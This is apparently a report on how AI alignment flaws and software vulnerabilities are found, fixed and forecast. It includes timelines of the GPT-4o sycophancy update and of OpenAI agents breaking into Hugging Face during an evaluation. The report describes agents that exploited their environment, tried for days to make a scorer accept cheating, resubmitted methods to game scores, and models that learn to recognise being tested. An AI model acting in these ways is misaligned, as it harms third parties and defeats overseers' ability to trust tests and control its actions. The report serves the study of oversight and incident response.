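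Tests can only set an upper limit on how common the flaw might be. If a model behaves well in all of *n* independent tests, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean tests, up to one conversation in 1,000 could still go wrong. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had one conversation a week, up to 500,000 conversations a week could go wrong at that rate, even if the tests perfectly resembled real use.

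Training can also remove the symptom a test measures and leave the cause, much as the AI-written patch for mruby stopped one exploit but left the mistake in the compiler. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, found that improvements from optimising a model for a single benchmark did not carry over to other tests. A model may even do better only because it has learned to recognise when it is being tested. In experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any fix that made the model more aware of being tested.

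Fixing one flaw can make another worse. Consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way to different wordings of a request, can reduce flattery. But Chen and colleagues cite evidence that it can also reinforce bad tendencies the model already has.

### How developers find flaws

Developers increasingly use AI to audit AI. In Petri, an open-source auditing tool, one model puts the target through an invented scenario over several turns and another scores the target's behaviour. Chen and colleagues used it to test Claude Opus 4.8 for ten kinds of flaw. The released version scored 72%, so the audit still found flaws after all of Anthropic's alignment training. Petri's scenarios are designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the score doesn't show how often users would see it.

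Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes two newer methods for finding flaws. Introspection adapters train a model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model for particular uses. Abstractive red-teaming searches for realistic failures of a model's character. Another study on the blog found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents. An audit that tests one agent at a time could therefore miss flaws that appear only in groups.

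Developers discover other flaws only when models are running. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies in its Frontier Risk Report, according to The Decoder. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have admitted that their models hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

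These results don't give a discovery rate comparable to CVEs per month. Audits measure how often a model misbehaves, and one auditor may count one flaw where another counts five. Nobody can yet estimate an acceleration factor for finding flaws in AI models.

### What automated researchers can fix

Chen and colleagues built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to reduce ten flaws in small open models with about 2 to 7 billion weights. The flaws included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and power seeking. Five agents worked on each flaw in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and saw the score before trying again.

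For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model that improves from 60% to 90% has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, whereas an ordinary average of 80%, 80% and 0% would be 53%. An agent therefore couldn't do well by fixing only the easiest symptom.

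For all ten flaws, the best method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. For sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap in two separate runs.

The comparison with people covered seven of the flaws. It used 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven flaws, taking an average of 6.4 hours. But the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. Still, an agent cost about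 $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. For a flaw with a good benchmark, being able to afford many attempts may matter more than having better ideas.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on the Petri audit, close to the released model's 72%. The 65% is probably inflated because the agent was optimising for that audit. The researchers didn't test whether the fixes would survive extensive further training.

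Some of the agents in the main experiments cheated. An automated monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 proposed methods, or 2.4%, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping to score higher by chance. None of the flagged methods became a reported fix. The true share may be higher, since the monitor could have missed cases.

### Flaws without a good score

In an earlier Anthropic experiment, agents worked on training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision and closed 97% of the performance gap for about $18,000. Results on that problem could also be scored quickly and automatically. Without such a score, somebody has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, and AI models have so far been poor at this.

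*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two safety research proposals, using 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) reran the test in November on newer models, which did no better. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

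Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, found a similar weakness outside safety research. Six models proposed 415 experiments based on seven papers about language processing, then ranked them. The study did not show that the models' top choices were better than the experiments they had proposed first. Other models judged the results, so this evidence is weaker than a comparison with experts.

Modest differences in judgement matter when there are many ideas to choose from. Suppose a team picks one of eight proposals in a knockout contest with three rounds. If the judge chooses the better proposal in each match 60% of the time, the best of the eight wins with probability 0.6³, or 22%. At 77% accuracy it wins 46% of the time, and with random choices 12.5%. If the team had a fast and reliable benchmark, it could try all eight instead of relying on the judge.

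Even a measurable flaw may be slow to fix if it appears only after an agent has worked for days. Five agents that each test one method at a time need 30 rounds to try 150 methods. If each round took three days, the search would last 90 days instead of the two that Chen and colleagues allowed.

When a flaw is hard to measure, it is also easier to mistake a bad fix for a good one. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research could contain serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, even if no model is trying to sabotage it. A developer would then record the flaw as fixed and release the next model with false confidence.

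### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Some expert testers think the model's behaviour feels slightly off | First signal |
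| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases the update | Exposure begins |
| 27 April | OpenAI recognises the problem | Detection |
| Late on 27 April | It changes the system prompt | Partial containment |
| 28–29 April | It restores the previous version, which takes about 24 hours | Containment |
| 2 May | It promises new tests and release rules | Lasting fix promised |

OpenAI contained the sycophancy about two days after detecting it and five days after starting the release. It could have avoided those five days by acting on the testers' doubts, but its formal tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the model. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy.

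OpenAI's early explanation was that several training changes had each looked beneficial but together made the model sycophantic. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The combined changes weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI could restore the old version without knowing which change was to blame, because doing so removed all of them, but it would need to know much more to release an improved version safely.

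OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch. The announcement gave no completion date for these changes, so the timeline has a date for containment but not for a lasting fix.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Most of the dates up to the end of July come from OpenAI's technical report. The two early signals come from *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

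| Date in 2026 | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices that models in testing are reaching the internet | First signal |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff let the evaluation continue | Second signal |
| 11–13 July | Agents are active inside Hugging Face's systems | Harm |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident | Detection by the victim |
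| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to evidence that its agents were involved; it blocks the evaluation | Detection and first containment |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved | Containment |
| 29 July | It shuts down one more version from the same family | Containment |
| 18 August | It announces stricter isolation and monitoring, and a two-week pause in some training | Work on a lasting fix |
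| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | Investigation |
| 20 September – 1 October | OpenAI pauses its most capable models after another one gains limited internet access | Recurrence |
| 18 November | It publishes new procedures | Lasting fix, not yet proven |

OpenAI blocked the evaluation within about a day of the July alert, but that was seven or eight weeks after the first signal. The delay came from how people handled the warnings. Hugging Face went public before OpenAI knew its own agents were involved. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

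Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Redwood researcher, Greenblatt (2026), writes in a summary of the same title that the agents had spent days trying to make the evaluation's scoring system accept cheating. Constantin reports that OpenAI found training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

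These findings changed what would count as a fix. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem, and later as the result of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Better isolation can keep such a model off the internet, but the model will still tend to cheat. OpenAI's August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), said the company was also changing its training to discourage this behaviour, but gave no figures for how often models cheated before and after.

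The August rules did set time limits for responding to warnings. The monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If it identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A rule like this might have stopped the evaluation on 27 June. However, OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

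OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. But about a month after the announcement, a research model gained limited internet access, which led to the pause described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The August measures had therefore not solved the problem, but OpenAI was still moving its work to the new systems when it announced the measures, so the incident doesn't show that the completed measures would have failed. During the September pause, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives guidelines for the safety documentation it thinks developers should have to produce before continuing any frontier training run of this kind.

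Under the November procedures, training runs without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Nobody gave such an order in June, so the automatic stop is probably the more important change. By early December the procedures were less than three weeks old, too new to call a lasting fix.

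### Reporting rules and the missing catalogue

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The accompanying voluntary code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, including 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

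OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on 20 July. Counted from then, the EU code's 5-day deadline would have been 25 July and California's 15-day deadline 4 August. OpenAI (2026) made its first public statement on 21 July, before either deadline. But the rules may not have applied. Constantin notes that the EU's may not cover the model that did most of the work, which OpenAI used only for internal research. OpenAI's framework for complying with both laws covers released models, but internal ones only in some cases. Flattery like GPT-4o's would probably not have counted as an incident under either law. Like the EU's reporting deadlines for software makers, these deadlines don't require anyone to fix the flaw.

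AI developers also have no widely used catalogue that works like CVE. Public databases of AI incidents exist, but they mostly collect reports of harm and seldom record when a developer fixed the cause. One of the software flaws that the agents exploited in the Hugging Face case is now listed as CVE-2026-66384, so other companies can find out whether they are affected. But the agents' tendency to cheat has no such entry, so other developers can't look up which models share it, how to test for it or which training reduced it. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers.

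### What developers would have to record

To make it possible to calculate a fix rate, developers would have to record at least these details for each flaw:

- a description precise enough for others to test, and the model versions affected
- the dates when the faulty version came into use, when somebody first noticed a problem, and when the developer confirmed it
- the date and type of each fix, with containment separate from retraining
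- the failure rate before and after, on the original test and on one that the people or agents making the fix never saw
- the date of the latest test and of any recurrence
- how many users or downloaded copies still have the faulty version.

Every developer would also have to use the same definition of a fix. Suppose a company confirms ten flaws and follows each for 180 days. It contains nine of them within a week. Retraining brings six below an agreed failure rate, but two of these return after the next round of training. The company's fix rate is 90% if containment is enough, 60% if the failure rate only has to fall below the agreed level once, and 40% if the fix has to last.

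## How can the gap be forecast, and how good have the forecasts been?

Forecasting the gap means predicting how many flaws people will find, how many they will fix, and how soon attackers will use the rest. Most published forecasts cover only one of these. The best-known forecasts for 2026 cover the number of CVEs and the time to exploit. The CVE forecasts are far too low, and the time-to-exploit forecasts use a curve that doesn't suit the data.

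### FIRST's forecasts of the CVE count

FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, forecasts the number of CVEs each year. On 11 February 2026 it forecast a median of 59,427 for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). The same method's full-year forecast for 2025 had an error of 7.48%.

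The tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 CVEs for 2026 by the morning of 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). The total has since passed 100,000 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*).

| Forecast for 2026 | Made in | Total | Excess by 14 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly baseline | February | 43,757 | 123% |
| FIRST's median | February | 59,427 | 64% |
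| Revised forecast | May and June | 65,632 | 49% |
| Projection reported by CISA | September | 96,000 | 2% |

The two February totals have caused confusion. In May, Gamblin, a member of FIRST's forecasting team, reported that CVEs were running 46.3% above forecast. That figure compares the 20,293 CVEs published from January to April with the 13,873 predicted for those months in a month-by-month forecast that adds up to 43,757. Gamblin also attributes the 43,757 total to FIRST's February forecast, but doesn't explain why it is 26% below the median FIRST announced. A total of 43,757 would have been lower than the number of CVEs in 2025.

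If FIRST's median forecast of 59,427 followed the same monthly pattern, it implied about 18,800 for January to April, and the overshoot was only 8%. *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) gives the 46.3% alongside the 59,427, which makes the median look much worse in April than it was.

The revised forecast also soon proved too low. Gamblin fitted it to daily counts from January 2020 to April 2026, and FIRST's June update rounded it to 66,000. The table compares the forecast with monthly counts from SOCRadar's *CVE trends* (2026).

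| Month of 2026 | Revised forecast | CVEs published | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 5,326 | 6,937 | 30% |
| June | 5,498 | 7,952 | 45% |
| July | 5,761 | 9,761 | 69% |
| August | 5,499 | 10,536 | 92% |
| Total | 22,084 | 35,186 | 59% |

SOCRadar's counts for March and April are only 3–5% above Gamblin's, so differences in counting explain little of the excess. The main problem was the method, exponential smoothing, which projects recent levels and trends forward and so could not anticipate the results of the AI searches that began in April. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) found that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 CVEs of high or critical severity in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Gamblin wrote that AI-assisted auditing would probably matter much more in the second half of the year, but the model did not account for it, and Gamblin's main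 caveat was that the total might be lower.

The September projection had a similar flaw. Greig reports that CISA counted more than 67,000 CVEs late that month and that experts projected 96,000 by the end of the year. That left at most 29,000 for the remaining 100 days or so, about 290 a day, although August had averaged 340. The projection therefore implied a slowdown, and the count passed 96,000 in less than two months.

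### What the wide interval got right

FIRST's interval did much better than its median. The interval still contained the total in mid-November, and Computer Weekly reported in February that FIRST considered 70,000 to 100,000 "entirely possible".

The interval runs from the median divided by 1.98 to the median multiplied by 1.98. This fits a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the total follows a bell curve. On that assumption, FIRST's forecast implied a 31% chance that 2026 would have fewer CVEs than 2025 and a 12% chance that it would have more than 97,664. A total that high would be surprising, but it wouldn't refute the forecast.

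The final total may still fall outside the interval. It will pass FIRST's upper limit of 117,673 if publication averages more than 417 CVEs a day from 14 November to the end of the year. The Zero Day Clock's redesigned site counts 57,883 CVEs in the first eight months, which implies about 540 a day from September to mid-November. At that pace, the total would pass the upper limit around 20 December and end the year near 123,000. At the average pace for the whole year, 308 a day, it would end near 112,000. The 540 figure combines counts from two trackers, but those counts would have to differ by about 15% to bring it down to 417.

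Statisticians can score an interval by adding its width to a penalty for any miss. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the result and the nearer end. Lower scores are better. If the 2026 total is 112,000, FIRST's interval scores about 88,000. If FIRST had instead relied on its 7.48% error from 2025 and forecast 55,000 to 63,900, its interval would be only 8,900 wide but would score about 970,000 for the same total. Even if the total is 123,000, the wide interval's score would be about a sixth of the narrow one's.

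The forecast is so cautious that it offers little help with planning, since a team that prepares for 30,000 CVEs needs far fewer people than one that prepares for 118,000. The February forecast also gave medians of 51,018 for 2027 and 53,289 for 2028. Publication would have to fall by about half for the 2027 median to be right.

FIRST's June update also covered the flaws that matter most to defenders, those with confirmed exploitation or a high estimated chance of it. Their number had stayed largely flat while the total rose, according to the summary in APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). This finding was closer to what followed than the forecasts of volume were, but it was too optimistic. The Zero Day Clock counts 852 flaws newly listed as exploited in 2025 and 674 in the first eight months of 2026, a 19% rise in the monthly average. Google's smaller count of exploited flaws rose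 by two thirds.

The update also noted that software makers were not releasing new versions more often, so users' patching work might stay steady for a while. Mozilla has since begun releasing Firefox more often.

### The Zero Day Clock's countdown

The Zero Day Clock projected that time to exploit would shrink to an hour and then to a minute, but the projected dates have varied. Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking* (2026) gave 2026 for one hour and 2028 for one minute. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (2026) later gave 2027 for one hour and no date for one minute. Strike's *1 minute* mentions that the investment firm a16z projected one minute during 2027. It adds that others disputed the figure and that the Clock then revised its method.

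An earlier page of the Zero Day Clock gives the formula:

TTE(*year*) = *a* × e^(−*b* × (*year* − 2018)).

TTE is time to exploit, *a* is the curve's value for 2018, and *b* determines how fast the curve falls. The site chose *a* and *b* by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the yearly medians.

Fitting this formula to the medians in Zero Day Clock's *Methodology* gives *a* = 794 days and *b* = 0.63. The curve explains 98.6% of the variance, above the site's minimum of 98%. But it doesn't reach one minute until 2040, so the dates in the press must come from other data or a different fitting method.

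| Method | One day | One hour | One minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on days, 2018–2026 | 2028 | 2033 | 2040 |
| Least squares on logarithms of days, 2018–2024 | 2024 | 2027 | 2030 |

When errors are measured in days, the large early medians have the most influence on the fit. The curve puts the 2024 median at about 19 days when it was half a day, but this adds little to the total error because the curve misses the 2019 median by 60 days. Fitting the logarithms of the medians gives equal percentage errors the same weight, so recent years matter much more. But zero has no logarithm, so this method has to leave out 2025 and 2026, when the median was zero. The choice of method alone changes the forecast of when the median will reach one minute by ten years.

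Both ends of the data are also biased, because catalogues recorded many early attacks late and attackers have had little time to exploit recent flaws. On jericho.blog, Brian Martin doubts that anyone can predict one minute from such data. The earlier calculation assumes that attackers never speed up, yet it gives a median of zero for any group of flaws watched for less than about 14 months, because at least half of the attacks seen by then came on or before publication day. The newest year on such a chart would therefore always seem to show instant exploitation.

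An exponential curve also never reaches zero, but real times are negative when attacks come before disclosure. The Clock set negative times to zero before calculating its medians, which hid the conflict. StackHawk (2026) reports that the site's trimmed mean has since fallen below zero, which the curve can't do. The curve also predicts a date for reaching any positive time, however short, but some catalogues record only the day of exploitation, so nobody could use them to check a forecast of one minute.

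The share of new CVEs that attackers exploit within a fixed number of days would be a better quantity to forecast. It must lie between 0% and 100%, and every group of CVEs has the same follow-up period. The Clock's redesigned site uses a 90-day limit in its chart of attacks by severity.

### A forecast that can be checked

A sound forecast of the gap starts with a quantity that somebody will publish on a known date. The forecaster then predicts inflow and outflow separately, gives an interval, names the events that would break the trend, and scores the forecast against the published figure.

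Anthropic's open-source dashboard is well suited to forecasting the gap because it counts both reports to maintainers and patches. A forecaster could predict how many reported flaws will be unpatched on 1 May 2027. The first update on or after that date would supply the answer. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic counted 5,087 reports and 629 patches, which left 4,458 reported flaws unpatched.

Discovery and patching need separate forecasts because, in past data, patching was much easier to predict. From May to late August, maintainers released 3.4 patches a day. Extending that rate would have given a forecast of about 650 patches by 2 November, within 4% of the actual 629. The same method would have given a forecast of about 28,400 candidate flaws, 25% below the actual 37,966.

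The table assumes that each rate holds for the 180 days from 2 November to 1 May. The starting rates are the averages since 22 May.

| Case | Reports per day | Patches per day | Unpatched on 1 May 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rates | 21.3 | 3.2 | 7,700 |
| Faster patching | 21.3 | 8.1 | 6,800 |
| Faster disclosure | 42.6 | 3.2 | 11,500 |
| Faster patching and disclosure | 42.6 | 8.1 | 10,700 |
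| Backlog held level | 21.3 | 21.3 | 4,458 |

The faster-patching case multiplies the patch rate by 2.5, the gain from perfect AI-written patches in the earlier example of a maintainer's working hours. Even if the patch rate rose that much immediately, the backlog would grow by about half. Holding the backlog level would take 6.6 times the current patch rate, and clearing it by May would take 14 times.

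The faster-disclosure case doubles the reporting rate, which would add about 3,800 reports by May. Anthropic could supply them from the 4,147 flaws that its reviewers have confirmed but it hasn't reported, though some of those duplicate known bugs. It also has 31,590 candidates that the outside firms haven't reviewed, and its new scanning service sends findings to maintainers without review.

All these cases assume that Anthropic doesn't change its definitions or remove a large batch of duplicates. If rates stayed constant, the share of reports with a patch would rise from 12.4% to 13.6% even as the backlog grew by 73%, so the share would be a poor target for the forecast.

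The dashboard has too few published readings to calculate an interval, but as a judgement, an 80% interval of 5,500 to 12,000 seems reasonable. The lower end would require maintainers to patch faster and Anthropic to slow its reports, as some maintainers have asked it to. The upper end is slightly above the faster-disclosure case. The interval extends further above 7,700 than below it because discovery has been harder to predict than patching.

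Several events could break the trend. Anthropic's shorter deadlines from January may make maintainers patch faster, or overwhelm them. A stronger model could produce many more reports. Anthropic could also remove duplicates again, as it did in the autumn, which would shrink the backlog without anyone fixing a flaw. A forecaster should decide in advance how to handle such a correction, and could, for example, score the forecast against both the old and new definitions.

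Forecasts of CVE counts need similar notes about disclosure policy. *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Project Zero's deadline will fall from 90 days to 60 in February 2027. If the new limit applies to reports sent after the change, flaws reported in January and February will all reach their deadlines in April. The team could then publish about twice its usual number that month without finding flaws any faster.

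When the result is known, the forecaster should also score a simple alternative, such as a prediction that the backlog won't change. A complicated model that can't beat it isn't worth using. A single result can't show whether the forecast's intervals are the right width, so the forecaster needs to repeat the exercise every few months.

### Forecasts for single vulnerabilities

A security team also needs to know which flaws attackers will use. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST publishes, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. It learns from past exploitation and information about each flaw. On 1 May 2026 it had scores for 329,934 CVEs, according to Gamblin.

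Because each EPSS score is a probability, anyone with good exploitation data can test whether the scores are accurate. If they are, then within 30 days attackers will exploit about one in ten of the flaws that score 10%. But EPSS depends on past patterns, so if AI suddenly makes exploits easier to build, the scores may be too low until EPSS is trained on the new attacks.

EPSS is most useful for deciding what to fix first. Suppose a company has 20 flaws that each score 40% and 2,000 that each score 1%. It should expect attackers to exploit about 8 of the first group and 20 of the second. When time is short, the company gains by far the most from fixing the 20 high-scoring flaws, but most of the flaws that attackers will exploit are in the larger group.

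Severity scores have the same limitation. The Zero Day Clock's 90-day chart shows attacks on 270 of every 10,000 critical flaws and 92 of every 10,000 high-severity ones. Yet 61% of the attacked flaws were rated below critical, because far more flaws have those lower ratings.

Gamblin used EPSS to forecast how many new CVEs would need urgent attention. The forecast was that GitHub and VulnCheck would together publish 10,800 CVEs from May to December, but that only 69 of these would be on CISA's list of exploited flaws or have an EPSS score above 10%. The figure of 69 could be a fair guide to the number of urgent fixes, but attackers may still exploit some of the other 10,731 CVEs. If those had an average EPSS score of 0.5%, for example, we would expect attackers to exploit about 54 of them within 30 days.

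In *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2025) tried to forecast the number of "sightings" of a single flaw, which include published attack code, scanner templates, online discussion and observed attacks. Their first model, SARIMAX, extended patterns in past counts and also used the flaw's severity score. It performed badly because it needs roughly 50 to 100 observations, while a new flaw may have only ten days of data. Some of its forecasts were negative, and its intervals often spanned several orders of magnitude.

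Poisson regression, a method designed for counts, can't give negative forecasts and worked better. When Bonhomme and Dulaunoy hid the latest data for one flaw, CVE-2025-59287, it still predicted too many sightings because it missed a recent drop. They suggest choosing the model by the recent trend. If sightings are rising, a logistic curve, which grows quickly and then levels off, is more suitable. If they are falling, an exponential decay works better:

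*y*(*t*) = *a* × e^(−*bt*) + *c*.

The constant *c* is the level at which activity settles. The Zero Day Clock's formula has no such constant. Adding a negative *c* would have let the clock's curve cross zero, though the available data could hardly have determined the value of *c*.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy show detailed results for only three flaws, give no overall error rate, and warn against treating the forecasts as precise. They also give every sighting the same weight, so a forecast of more sightings may just mean more discussion. For now, their method is better suited to spotting flaws that are attracting attention than to predicting attacks.

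### Forecasts of harm

Expert opinions about future attacks are often too vague to score. Greig reports that Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, expects AI-assisted discovery and exploitation to keep growing in the "short-to medium-term". She is probably right, but her forecast has no amount or date. A testable version would give the probability that Google counts more than, say, 300 flaws both disclosed and exploited in 2027. For comparison, the 2026 total would be about 210 if the January-to-August pace continued.

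Even that would be a forecast of exploited flaws rather than harm, because attackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands. Verizon's yearly figure for the share of breaches that begin with an exploited flaw comes closer to measuring harm, and was 31% in the 2026 edition. If Verizon keeps to the same calendar, the next edition will be the first to cover the months when AI discovery surged, so its figure is a good one to forecast now.
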